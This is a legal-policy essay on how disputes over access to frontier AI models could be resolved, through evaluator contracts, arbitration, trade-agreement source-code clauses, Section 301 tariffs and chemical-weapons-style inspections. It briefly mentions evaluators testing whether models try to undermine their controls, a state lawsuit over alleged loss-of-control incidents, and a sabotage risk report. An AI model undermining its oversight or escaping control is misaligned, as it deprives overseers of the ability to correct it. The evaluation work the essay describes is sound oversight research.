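Anthropic named Faculty, a London firm owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but had not yet settled what Faculty could see or report. English courts don't enforce a bare agreement to negotiate, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Walford v Miles* (1992), so under English law Faculty could not have sued to enforce such an announcement.

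The pledges left terms on publication and confidentiality to negotiate. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources. The companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals, and the talks covered having company employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

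By 15 October Anthropic had agreed terms with METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Newer partners have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

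On 16 November OpenAI announced signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which began in London, is to place six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

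Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed models, periods and questions, and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo's team may hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, but can ask to speak to others. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but concludes that they don't fulfill Altman's promise.

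The evaluators probably can't sue over that shortfall. Their rights come from the agreements they signed, and commercial contracts often state that the written terms replace all earlier promises.

Apollo would have a better claim over redactions than over access to a particular training record. OpenAI agreed not to remove material simply because a finding is unfavourable, and an arbitrator could read a disputed passage in confidence and decide whether it contained a secret. If Apollo demanded a training record, OpenAI could cite one of the agreed reasons for withholding it. If English law governed the contract, OpenAI would have to use this discretion honestly and rationally, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), and Apollo would have to prove more than a mistaken decision.

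OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for "oversight and dispute resolution". An evaluator can normally enforce such protocols only if its contract incorporates them.

Government institutes have disclosed few terms of their agreements with developers. In August 2024 the American institute now called CAISI announced memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that these provided for access to major new models before and after release, but it mentions no deadline, penalty or tribunal. Governments normally use such memorandums to record cooperation without creating legal obligations. If these two follow that practice, the institute could not have sued a developer for withholding a model.

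### How an arbitration works

Arbitrators have power only over parties that have agreed to arbitrate, usually through a clause in their contract. The clause should cover all disputes connected with the evaluation. Otherwise, arbitrators might hear a dispute about fees while a court hears a related one about leaked test questions. Most clauses adopt the rules of an institution, such as the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA) or the SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm, which can appoint arbitrators if the parties don't.

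The contract should also name a governing law, which determines what the contract means, and a seat. The seat is the place where the arbitration is legally based, and its courts can remove a biased arbitrator or set aside the award. A London evaluator and a San Francisco developer could choose English law and a seat in San Francisco. That seat would suit the evaluator if it expected to need urgent help from a court, because the local courts have direct power over the developer.

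Typically, each side picks one arbitrator and those two choose a chair. Arbitrators must disclose their ties to the parties. This could rule out many candidates, because people who understand frontier models have often worked for a developer or received money from one.

Forming a tribunal can take months, but an emergency arbitrator can order temporary measures in the meantime. The SCC aims to appoint one within 24 hours, and the emergency arbitrator then has five days to decide. The LCIA allows three days for the appointment and another 14 for the decision.

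The full tribunal receives written arguments and documents, questions witnesses at a hearing, and issues an award. This process is slow. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which runs one of the largest arbitration institutions, reported that its cases with a final award in 2020 had taken 26 months on average.

If the developer ignores the award, the evaluator can ask a court to enforce it under the New York Convention of 1958. More than 170 states have joined the convention, including the United States, Britain, China and every EU member. The court does not rehear the case and can refuse enforcement only on the grounds in Article V. The developer must prove one of the first five grounds below, while the court can raise either of the last two itself.

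| Ground for refusal | How it might arise in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| A party lacked legal capacity, or the arbitration agreement was invalid | An employee signed the contract without authority |
| A party had no proper notice or could not present its case | The tribunal relied on secret test questions that the developer could not examine |
| The award goes beyond what the parties submitted | The contract covered one model, but the tribunal ordered access to another |
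| The tribunal or procedure did not match the agreement | The contract required an arbitrator with machine-learning expertise, but none had it |
| The award is not yet binding, or a court at the seat has set it aside or suspended it | A London court annulled the award before the evaluator took it to California |
| The enforcing country's law does not allow arbitration of the subject | The tribunal imposed a penalty that only a regulator may impose |
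| Enforcement would violate that country's public policy | The award required access that the government had prohibited |

Showing secret test questions only to the developer's outside experts, as a court might do with test logs, would give the developer a fair chance to respond.

American courts interpret public policy narrowly. In *Parsons & Whittemore* (1974), an American company had abandoned a paper mill in Egypt after the two countries broke off relations in 1967. The company argued that enforcing an award against it would contradict American foreign policy, but a federal appeals court rejected the argument and enforced the award. On that reasoning, an informal White House request would probably not prevent enforcement, but a licence requirement probably would while it was in force. The contract should therefore say who must apply for a licence and how quickly.

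### Technical disputes

An ordinary arbitrator may struggle to decide whether a test environment was adequate. In expert determination, the parties instead ask a specialist to answer a defined technical question. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model completed 30 of 100 hacking tasks, and the developer says a broken network tool spoiled 12 of the tasks. A specialist could inspect the tool, rerun those 12 tasks and give an answer within weeks. Arbitrators would be better suited to deciding whether the contract lets the evaluator publish the score.

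Under English law, an expert's answer generally binds the parties unless there was fraud or the expert answered the wrong question. Many contracts also allow a challenge for obvious error. The New York Convention does not cover expert determinations, so if the developer ignored the answer, the evaluator would have to bring a claim for breach of contract. The parties can reduce this problem by requiring their arbitrators to accept the expert's answer, which the arbitrators can then include in an enforceable award.

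A standing technical neutral is a specialist whom the parties appoint before testing begins. Construction contracts often provide for a similar panel that follows the project from the start. A neutral who already knew the model and the test setup could decide an access dispute in days. The parties would have to pay a retainer even if no dispute arose, and should share it so that the neutral doesn't depend on the developer.

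The Channel Tunnel contract combined these methods in a tiered clause. It sent disputes first to a panel of three independent experts, which had 90 days to decide, and then to arbitration in Brussels. When the contractors threatened to stop work on the tunnel's cooling system, the owners asked an English court for an injunction. In *Channel Tunnel Group v Balfour Beatty* (1993), the House of Lords held that the court had the power to grant one but declined to do so, largely because it would have pre-empted the panel and the arbitrators. An evaluation contract with a tiered clause should therefore say that either side can seek urgent relief at any stage, and its deadlines should be much shorter than 90 days.

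A neutral also needs reliable records. *AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype Finnish platform on which companies and universities can test AI together. It separates each organisation's data and logs administrative actions and service use. If an independent operator kept similar logs for an evaluation, a neutral could check who had closed an account and which tests had already run. The prototype was not designed for examining a frontier model's weights, which would need much stronger security.

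### A developer cuts off access

Suppose a London evaluator has a $500,000 contract to test an unreleased model from a San Francisco developer, which plans to release it on 15 June. On 1 June, with ten days of testing left, the developer closes the evaluator's accounts, saying that a tester copied transcripts onto a personal laptop. The evaluator thinks the real reason is a bad preliminary result.

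If the evaluator acts on 2 June, it can expect a decision at very different times depending on what the contract provides.

| Remedy | Likely decision | Time left before release |
|---|---|---|
| Standing neutral with a three-day deadline | 5 June | 10 days |
| Urgent order from a San Francisco court | 5 to 8 June | 7 to 10 days |
| Emergency arbitrator under SCC rules | 8 June | 7 days |
| Emergency arbitrator under LCIA rules | 19 June | None |
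| Expert whom the parties still have to choose | July | None |
| Expedited arbitration | Early the next year | None |
| Ordinary arbitration at the ICC's 2020 average | August, two years later | None |

Only the standing neutral is sure to leave enough time for all the tests, provided the developer complies immediately. The SCC's emergency arbitrator would leave time for most of them.

A copied transcript could be a real security problem, so an emergency arbitrator would probably try to protect both sides, for example by restoring the evaluator's access only on the developer's premises and computers. The arbitrator is less likely to delay the release, because a delay could cost the developer far more than the evaluator could repay if the evaluator lost the case. The evaluator should also ask for an order to preserve the exact model version and the test logs, which would put little burden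 on the developer and allow the tests to continue after the release.

If the developer ignored an emergency arbitrator's order, the evaluator would need a court to enforce it. In *Yahoo v Microsoft* (2013), a New York federal court confirmed an emergency arbitrator's order that Yahoo continue moving its search services in Taiwan and Hong Kong to Microsoft's technology. But in *Chinmax v Alere* (2011), a California federal court held that an emergency arbitrator's order was not final, so the court could not review it under the New York Convention. For the San Francisco evaluation, the evaluator might therefore need to ask a judge directly for a temporary order. In *Toyo Tire v Continental Tire* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California held that judges can issue such orders to preserve the parties' positions until arbitrators can act.

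Damages would be a poor substitute for access. If the developer had already paid $300,000 of the fee, and the evaluator saved $50,000 by not finishing the work, the evaluator's basic loss would be:

damages = $500,000 − $300,000 − $50,000 = $150,000

A developer might pay $150,000 to avoid a damaging report before a major release. Customers and the public would lose the information but could not normally claim under the contract. The evaluator can use this to support a request for urgent access, by arguing that money would not repair the harm.

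The quickest remedy may be a right to speak publicly. The contract could let the evaluator announce within a day that it had lost access and list the tests it had not finished. OpenAI agreed to a similar right for Apollo, which can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The possibility of such an announcement would give the developer a reason to settle before the release.

### Duties that a contract can't remove

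An arbitration clause binds the parties but not the regulators who supervise them. In *EEOC v Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court let a federal agency sue an employer even though the affected employee had agreed to arbitrate. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state described as 80 loss-of-control incidents. An arbitration clause in one of OpenAI's evaluation contracts would not have prevented that lawsuit. The AI Office could also order its own evaluation even if arbitrators had found a private one adequate.

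Arbitrators can consider statutes when deciding a contract dispute. In *Mitsubishi v Soler* (1985), the US Supreme Court allowed arbitrators to hear claims under American competition law. But in *Eco Swiss* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts must annul an award that violates EU competition law if they would annul awards for breaching national public policy. It remains unsettled whether the AI Act's rules have the same status.

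The EU's Whistleblower Directive also protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors' staff as well as employees, and no agreement, including one to arbitrate future disputes, can waive its protections. It is less clear how far the Directive helps an evaluator's employee who works in San Francisco. An evaluation contract should therefore expressly allow the evaluator and its staff to report suspected breaches to regulators.

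### Government evaluators and immunity

State immunity can protect a government institute from a developer's claim, but does not stop the institute from bringing its own. If AISI leaked a model's weights and the developer sued in California, the suit would effectively be against the United Kingdom, because AISI is part of a government department. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act would block the case unless an exception applied. One exception allows American courts to confirm an arbitration award against a state that agreed to arbitrate, if the arbitration takes place in the United States or a treaty such as the New York Convention covers the award.

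Even then, the developer could generally seize only property that the state used for commercial activity in the United States. The developer could ask AISI to waive its immunity from seizure as well as from lawsuits, but a government may refuse. Insurance would be a more realistic compromise because it could compensate the developer without exposing government property to seizure.

The developer could also sue in England, where the British government has no foreign-state immunity. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 allows claims for damages but generally prevents courts from ordering the government to perform a contract. A judge could instead declare that AISI had to delete the developer's data, and the government would be expected to comply.

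ENISA is an EU agency, so its contracts can give jurisdiction to the EU's Court of Justice, and creditors can't seize EU assets without that court's permission. A developer should therefore agree with ENISA on insurance and on which court will hear disputes before it hands over a model.

### Publication and unequal bargaining power

English law treats arbitration as confidential by default, so if a tribunal found that a developer had cut off access without good reason, the evaluator might be unable to tell anyone. Confidentiality clauses in the evaluation contract can have a similar effect. One contract seen by Reuters barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

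Some secrecy is justified, because a report that explained how to exploit an unfixed flaw could help attackers. The contract could delay publication of those details for a fixed period while allowing the evaluator to publish its main finding immediately. It should also allow either side to publish the outcome of a dispute, with any real secrets removed.

METR already works under some terms like these. Participating companies received a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) one week before the planned publication date, as notice and not for approval. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report and discussed the redactions in the public version. This gave readers an outside opinion on what Anthropic had removed.

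Evaluators may be reluctant to enforce even good terms, especially through arbitration, because developers choose whom to invite back. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies affected its risk report. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims. After METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, they said that fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced their drafting.

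Financial ties can make the problem worse. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's evaluation work, and the two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Outside funding could help an evaluator pay for a claim. Commercial funders normally take a share of the money their client wins, so they would have little interest in a claim for access. A charity could fund such claims instead, or all the large developers could pay into a fund with an independent board. A developer could still drop the evaluator afterwards, but a minimum contract term or a substantial termination payment would give the evaluator some protection.

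More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings and be protected from retaliation. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, partly to prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. Such terms could include urgent relief and a right to publish, so an evaluator would not have to risk losing a contract by asking for them. Developers could still look for an evaluator willing to accept weaker terms, but the AI Office could discourage this by giving little weight to outside evaluations that lacked these protections.

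## Disputes between states under trade and investment agreements

Only governments can bring cases under a trade agreement, so an AI developer that objects to a foreign demand for access has to persuade its own government to take up the dispute. That government can ask an international panel to rule on the demand, or impose tariffs and other penalties without a panel ruling. In a few cases the developer could also bring a claim directly against the foreign state as an investor.

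Source-code clauses are the trade rules most directly relevant to model access. They bar a government from demanding source code, the text of a program as engineers write it, as a condition of entering its market. They protect software companies from officials who might pass trade secrets to local competitors.

### What the source-code clauses forbid

The USMCA has bound the United States, Mexico and Canada since July 2020. Under Article 19.16, in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, no member may require the transfer of source code owned by a person of another member, or access to it, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The ban also covers any algorithm "expressed in that source code", meaning a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result.

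A regulator or court may still require a company to hand over code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review Oct 2025* (2025), by the American consumer group Public Citizen, argues that this exception is too narrow because a regulator may need to see the code before it has grounds to investigate, and because the clause limits independent audits. The first point seems overstated, because a regulator can inspect or examine a particular model without suspecting a breach. The second is stronger. The exception lets a regulator obtain code for itself, and an auditor working for the regulator could probably see it too, but a law that made developers open their code to private auditors would be harder to defend.

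The CPTPP links Britain with Japan, Canada, Australia and other Pacific countries, but not with the United States. Its Article 14.17 doesn't mention algorithms. According to the text in Intellectual Property Watch's *TPP Article 14.17* (2015), it covers only "mass-market software" and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. A model offered only to selected partners, as Mythos 5 was, might fall outside it. The article allows governments to order changes to code to comply with the law, and it preserves commercial contracts and disclosure in patent cases. It has no exception for regulators in general, so a regulator that wanted a popular chatbot's code would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions.

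The EU's trade agreement with New Zealand, in force since May 2024, has a newer clause that gives regulators much more latitude. It also protects source code without mentioning algorithms, but it lets regulators, courts and bodies that certify products see the code before or after a sale to check compliance with any law, again with safeguards against disclosure. A demand from the AI Office would fit easily within that exception.

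By contrast, the source-code article in the UK government's *UK-Australia Free Trade Agreement Chapter 14* does not apply to information that a government holds or processes, or to measures for collecting it. AISI could therefore argue that the article does not cover its test records. A panel would probably resist extending this argument to source code itself, since any government could then avoid the ban by collecting the code.

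### Source code, weights and queries

The clauses apply differently depending on whether an evaluator asks for a model's source code, its weights, or the ability to query it with the safeguards off.

| Demand | USMCA | CPTPP | EU–New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Banned as a condition of sale, but allowed for a specific examination | Banned for mass-market software unless a general exception applies | Allowed for checking compliance |
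| Model weights | Unclear, but allowed for a specific examination even if the ban covers them | Probably outside the ban | Probably outside the ban, and otherwise allowed for checking compliance |
| Queries with safeguards off | Outside the ban | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |

Weights are the difficult case because engineers write the training program but not the weights it produces, which contain no readable instructions. ICPA, an association of trade-compliance specialists, notes in its *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) that the USMCA doesn't expressly address weights or training data.

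Suppose Canada demanded the weights of an American model. The US government could argue that weights determine the steps a model takes, and so contain an algorithm. Canada could reply that the clause protects only algorithms expressed in source code, while the weights are in a separate file. Canada's reading fits the wording better, but Canada could still lose, because trade judges have sometimes applied old words to new technology. In a 2009 case about Chinese restrictions on foreign media, the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Appellate Body held that China's promise to open distribution of sound recordings covered music sold over the internet.

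An evaluator who queries a model without safeguards gets its answers, not its code, even if the developer has to change some code to switch the safeguards off. A government that objected to a demand for such access would need a rule that is not about source code, such as the USMCA's ban on treating foreign digital products less favourably than similar domestic ones. This helps evaluators, because queries without safeguards are enough for an AAL-1 audit.

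A regulator might also argue that it never made access a condition of sale, because it only fines developers that refuse. This argument would be unconvincing if the regulator could also take the model off the market, as the European Commission can.

### The gap between the United States and the EU

None of these clauses helps an American developer in a dispute with the AI Office. The EU belongs to neither the USMCA nor the CPTPP, and the deal it reached with the United States at Turnberry in July 2025 set tariff levels but created no panel to hear disputes.

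The WTO's planned *Agreement on Electronic Commerce* would not fill the gap. The United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in October 2023, and the text that negotiators published in July 2024 has none. Under a draft of the agreement, it would also create no obligations for WTO members that haven't accepted it. According to ICPA, 67 members adopted an interim route towards the agreement in 2026.

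The United States could still rely on the WTO's older services agreement, GATS, under which the EU made commitments on computer services. It would have to show that the AI Act worsens the competitive position of American developers compared with similar European ones. It would help that most frontier developers are American, but the Act presumes systemic risk above a threshold of computing operations, regardless of the developer's nationality. The AI Office's first requests also went to companies in Europe and Asia. If Mistral AI had to give evaluators the same access as OpenAI did, the American case would be weak.

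### How a panel case proceeds

A source-code case is more likely in Canada than in Europe. Canada consulted the public on AI transparency from July to September 2026, and ICPA reports that commentators were by then arguing whether AI oversight is compatible with Article 19.16. Tracking incidents, one of the consultation's themes, wouldn't require source code. But suppose Canada went further and made every frontier developer deposit its source code and weights with a regulator before selling a model.

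The United States could request consultations on 1 March 2027. If these failed, it could ask for a panel after 75 days, on 15 May. The two governments would then choose the panellists, normally five. If the last one took office on 1 July, the panel's initial report would be due 150 days later, on 28 November, and its final report on 28 December. The USMCA provides no appeal, and the two countries would have 45 days to agree on a solution. From 11 February 2028, the United States could suspend trade benefits of equivalent value without permission, although Canada could ask the panel to rule that the retaliation was excessive.

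Real cases can take longer. The United States requested formal consultations over Mexico's restrictions on genetically modified corn in June 2023, and the panel issued its final report in December 2024. The panel found that Mexico had no adequate risk assessment to support the restrictions, and Mexico withdrew them within two months. The USMCA's digital chapter doesn't require a risk assessment, but a government defending a demand for model weights should still expect a panel to ask for its evidence. ICPA had found no completed panel report under that chapter by October 2026. The United States declined in July 2026 to renew the USMCA in its current form. The agreement's rules still apply, but its three members must now review it every year until 2036.

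A WTO case has similar stages. Governments consult for 60 days, after which the complainant can insist on a panel, normally of three people. If the panel finds a breach and the losing government doesn't comply within a reasonable time, the winner asks the WTO for permission to retaliate. The permitted amount is

maximum yearly retaliation = yearly trade lost because of the unlawful measure

If a country unlawfully excluded a model that would have earned its American developer $300 million a year there, the United States could restrict that country's trade by up to $300 million a year. The developer would receive no money, even for sales lost before the deadline to comply. By then, winning the dispute would probably do more for sales of the developer's next model than for sales of the excluded one.

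### Safety and security exceptions

A government that breaks a trade rule can still defend itself under a general exception. For digital trade, the USMCA and the CPTPP both borrow exceptions from GATS, which allows measures necessary to protect public morals or order, or human life and health. It also allows measures needed to enforce laws that are consistent with the agreement, including laws on safety, fraud and privacy. The government must show that no less restrictive measure would have worked, and it can't apply the measure in an arbitrary or unjustifiably discriminatory way.

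*US–Gambling* shows how strict the second test can be. Antigua and Barbuda complained in 2003 that American laws shut out its betting websites. The Appellate Body accepted in 2005 that the laws were necessary to protect public morals. The United States still lost, because it hadn't shown that it applied the same ban to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. In December 2007 arbitrators let Antigua retaliate by suspending its protection of American copyrights and other intellectual property, up to a value of $21 million a year, though Antigua had asked for $3.4 billion.

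Canada's hypothetical deposit rule would be hard to justify under either test. The United States could point out that evaluators can test weights on the developer's own hardware, so Canada would need to explain why it had to hold a copy. Canada would also lose if the rule exempted Cohere, a Toronto developer, without a good reason. It could much more easily defend a rule requiring supervised testing of every model above the same threshold.

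The security exceptions are wider. The USMCA and the CPTPP let a government take any measure it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. GATS has a similar exception but limits it to particular situations, such as war or another emergency in international relations. In *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel decided that it could check whether such an emergency existed. The United States disagrees and maintains that each government judges its own security.

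If a model can hack into banks and hospitals, a foreign government could plausibly cite the security exception to demand tests, and the developer's home state could plausibly cite it to forbid them. The United States might have made the second argument if Europe had complained about the export order of June 2026. A panel that accepted both arguments would leave the dispute over access unresolved.

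### No working court of appeal

A government that loses before a WTO panel can appeal to the seven-member Appellate Body, but that body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. If the government appeals anyway, nobody can decide the appeal, so the WTO can't adopt the panel's report or authorise retaliation.

The United States has itself blocked a WTO ruling by appealing it. In September 2020, a panel found that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. The United States appealed the next month, and the ruling never took effect.

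The EU, China, Japan, Britain and other World Trade Organization members have set up an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between them. In July 2025, the arbitrators decided a dispute over Chinese court orders that had stopped patent holders from suing abroad. They reversed a panel's main conclusions and largely found for the EU. A dispute between the EU and China over access to a Chinese model could therefore end in a binding ruling. The United States hasn't joined, so a ruling in a case between it and the EU would bind the loser only if the loser didn't appeal or the two agreed on special arrangements. Since 2021, EU law has allowed the Commission to retaliate when an opponent blocks a ruling by appealing.

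### Claims by the developer as an investor

Investment treaties let some foreign companies take a state to arbitration for seizing or mistreating their property. An American developer would struggle to use one against the AI Office. The EU has no such treaty with the United States. Poland, Romania and some other member states do, but Ireland, France and Germany don't, and the demand would come from the Commission, not from a member state. The developer would also need an investment in the country concerned, and selling subscriptions online from California may not count as one.

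Moving a subsidiary to gain a treaty's protection usually fails once the dispute is foreseeable. Philip Morris tried this through Hong Kong when Australia proposed plain cigarette packets, and a tribunal dismissed its claim in 2015. Another Philip Morris company lost its case against Uruguay in 2016, largely because the tribunal accepted the country's power to regulate for public health.

The USMCA allows investor claims only between the United States and Mexico. Most investors must first spend up to 30 months in the local courts, and they can't claim for indirect expropriation, in which a state leaves the owner in possession but destroys the property's value. If an evaluator tested a model and returned it, that would hardly count as expropriation. If a government gave the weights to a local competitor, the developer would have a serious claim but would usually receive only money.

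### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, already has a dispute clause. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it that month, although a signature alone doesn't bind a government to carry out a treaty. Article 29 requires governments that disagree about the convention to seek a settlement through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, including the conference of member states that oversees it. It gives no court or tribunal the power to decide a dispute against a government's will.

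The convention also doesn't give foreign evaluators a right to examine a developer's models. A government could use the convention's meetings to complain that another country tolerated dangerous AI, but it couldn't demand access to the models under the convention.

### Tariffs without a panel

The United States often acts alone instead of bringing a dispute under an agreement. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate foreign practices that it considers unreasonable or discriminatory and that burden American commerce. USTR consults the foreign government, takes public comments and decides the case itself. Penalties can include tariffs on unrelated goods, or fees and restrictions on services.

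USTR used Section 301 against digital taxes during Trump's first term. USTR's *Section 301* records a report on France's tax in December 2019, hearings in January 2020 and a decision on tariffs that July. The United States suspended the tariffs while governments negotiated a global tax deal. In February 2025 Trump told USTR to consider renewing the old cases, and he later threatened countries over digital "Legislation, Rules, or Regulations" as well as taxes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration warns France and other nations about tax on Big Tech*. Those words are broad enough to include the AI Act.

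USTR also threatened European companies by name in 2025. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists DHL, SAP and Mistral AI among them. Restricting Mistral's American business would draw AI developers back into the conflict and give Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, a reason to oppose strict enforcement against its rivals.

In April 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Congress that his office had possible Section 301 actions "in draft", according to The Korea Times (2026). He was also talking to the European Commission about the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. On 23 July, the Commission fined Google €890 million under that law. The next day, Trump announced an immediate Section 301 investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says U.S. will investigate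 EU trade practices* (2026).

USTR doesn't seem to have opened the Section 301 investigation. On 28 November, Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging Trump to formally begin it. The Democrats' victory in that month's congressional elections doesn't prevent him from doing so, because Section 301 requires no vote in Congress.

| American measure | Status in late November 2026 |
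|---|---|
| Section 301 cases on the digital taxes of France, Italy, Spain and Austria | Investigations that could end in tariffs |
| Section 301 case on EU fines against technology companies | Announced by Trump on 24 July, apparently not formally opened |
| Section 301 case on European industrial overcapacity | Tariff of up to 15% proposed, or 20% if talks or existing commitments prove unsatisfactory |
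| Visa bans on five Europeans over online regulation | Announced in December 2025 |

The status of the tax cases comes from The Insider's *FT*, which relays the Financial Times. The overcapacity case concerns factories, not software, and USTR will hold hearings from 25 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). The US could still use the higher rate in an argument about AI, because it would judge for itself whether talks with the EU had been satisfactory. The Commission insists that the Turnberry deal caps tariffs on EU goods at 15%, according to Frankl's *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück* (2026).

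### Discrimination or the right to regulate

American officials say that Europe writes its digital rules to target American companies and then profits from the fines. Greer calculated that Google's fines alone exceeded 2% of the EU budget, according to *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026). A Townhall column quotes Benjamin Haddad, France's Europe minister, calling one Google fine "a new revenue stream". *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, argues for investigating the DMA if talks fail.

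The EU replies that any company selling to Europeans must follow European law, wherever it is based. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, defended the Google fine as protection for consumers, who have a right to hear about cheaper offers. The Commission also points out that the DMA applies to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

The American complaint is more persuasive about the DMA than about model evaluations. The DMA's size thresholds mostly catch American companies, and its fines protect businesses that compete with them. Evaluations test a model for dangers that don't depend on the developer's nationality. The complaint about evaluations would be stronger if the Commission examined American models closely but not comparable European ones, or if it used what it learned to help European developers.

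Threats have sometimes worked faster than a panel could have. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax to keep trade talks with Washington going, and it completed the repeal in March 2026 without any panel ruling. The talks collapsed in August, so Canada gave up the tax without getting a deal. Greer has also cited France's decision not to raise its own tax to 6%.

The AI Office has not backed down so far. It sent its first formal requests a month after Trump announced the July investigation, and questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again in November. But those requests demanded little of the companies, and the Commission will find it harder to hold its position if it proposes a large fine or orders a developer to withdraw a model. Retaliation would then fall mainly on European exporters of cars or wine, who would have a strong reason to ask the Commission to settle.

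The EU could challenge such tariffs at the WTO, whose members have promised not to judge each other's breaches unilaterally, but Washington could block the ruling by appealing. The EU could also use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that lets it restrict trade, services and public contracts when a foreign government uses economic pressure to change EU policy. A qualified majority of member states would have to support this, and they disagree about how far to provoke Washington. When EU leaders discussed a common digital tax in November 2026, Ireland strongly opposed it and Germany, Sweden and others had reservations, according to InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ αντιτίθενται στον ψηφιακό φόρο που συζητά η ΕΕ* (2026).

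Visa bans put pressure on individuals. In December 2025 the State Department barred five people whom it accused of promoting censorship of Americans. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. The other four ran private organisations that research or campaign against online abuse and disinformation. One of those four, Imran Ahmed, was a permanent US resident, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

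The visa bans concerned online speech, not AI safety, but they applied to private researchers as well as officials. A European evaluator who published a damaging report on an American model could fear similar treatment. Losing a visa would be especially serious for anyone who had agreed to test the weights only on the developer's premises in California.

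## International panels and inspection bodies

A trade panel takes a year or more to decide whether a government broke a trade rule. An international body for disputes over AI models would have to decide within days whether an evaluator should get access, and on what terms. It might also send its own inspectors. No such body exists for AI, but states have given inspectors similar powers over chemical weapons and nuclear material.

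### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects sites that states have declared, including private chemical plants. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any place under the other's control, declared or not.

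A state with doubts about another should normally ask it for an explanation, which is due within 10 days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the doubting state can ask the OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, to obtain a fuller one. But it can skip these steps and request an inspection at once.

The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither of the two states in dispute may vote. If both sit on the Council, the 31 votes must come from the other 39 members, so the inspection proceeds if nine of them decline to vote against it.

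The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable.

| Step | Latest time |
|---|---|
| The OPCW notifies the inspected state | 12 hours before the team arrives in the country |
| The team reaches the site | 36 hours after arrival |
| The two sides stop negotiating the site's boundary | 72 hours after the team reaches the site |
| The team gets access inside the boundary | 108 hours after arrival |
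| The inspection ends | 84 hours after it begins, unless the inspected state agrees to more |
| The team sends a preliminary report | 72 hours after it returns |
| The inspected state sees a draft of the final report | 20 days after the inspection |
| The team submits the final report | 30 days after the inspection |

Even if the inspected state uses all the time it is allowed, the team should finish about eight days after arriving. The OPCW can start quickly because it has permanent inspectors and money set aside. Teams investigating an alleged use of chemical weapons can deploy in under 24 hours, according to the International Peace Institute (2017).

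Delay also gives the inspected state less opportunity to hide evidence than it might seem, because inspectors can photograph vehicles leaving the site and take air and soil samples around it while the two sides argue about the boundary.

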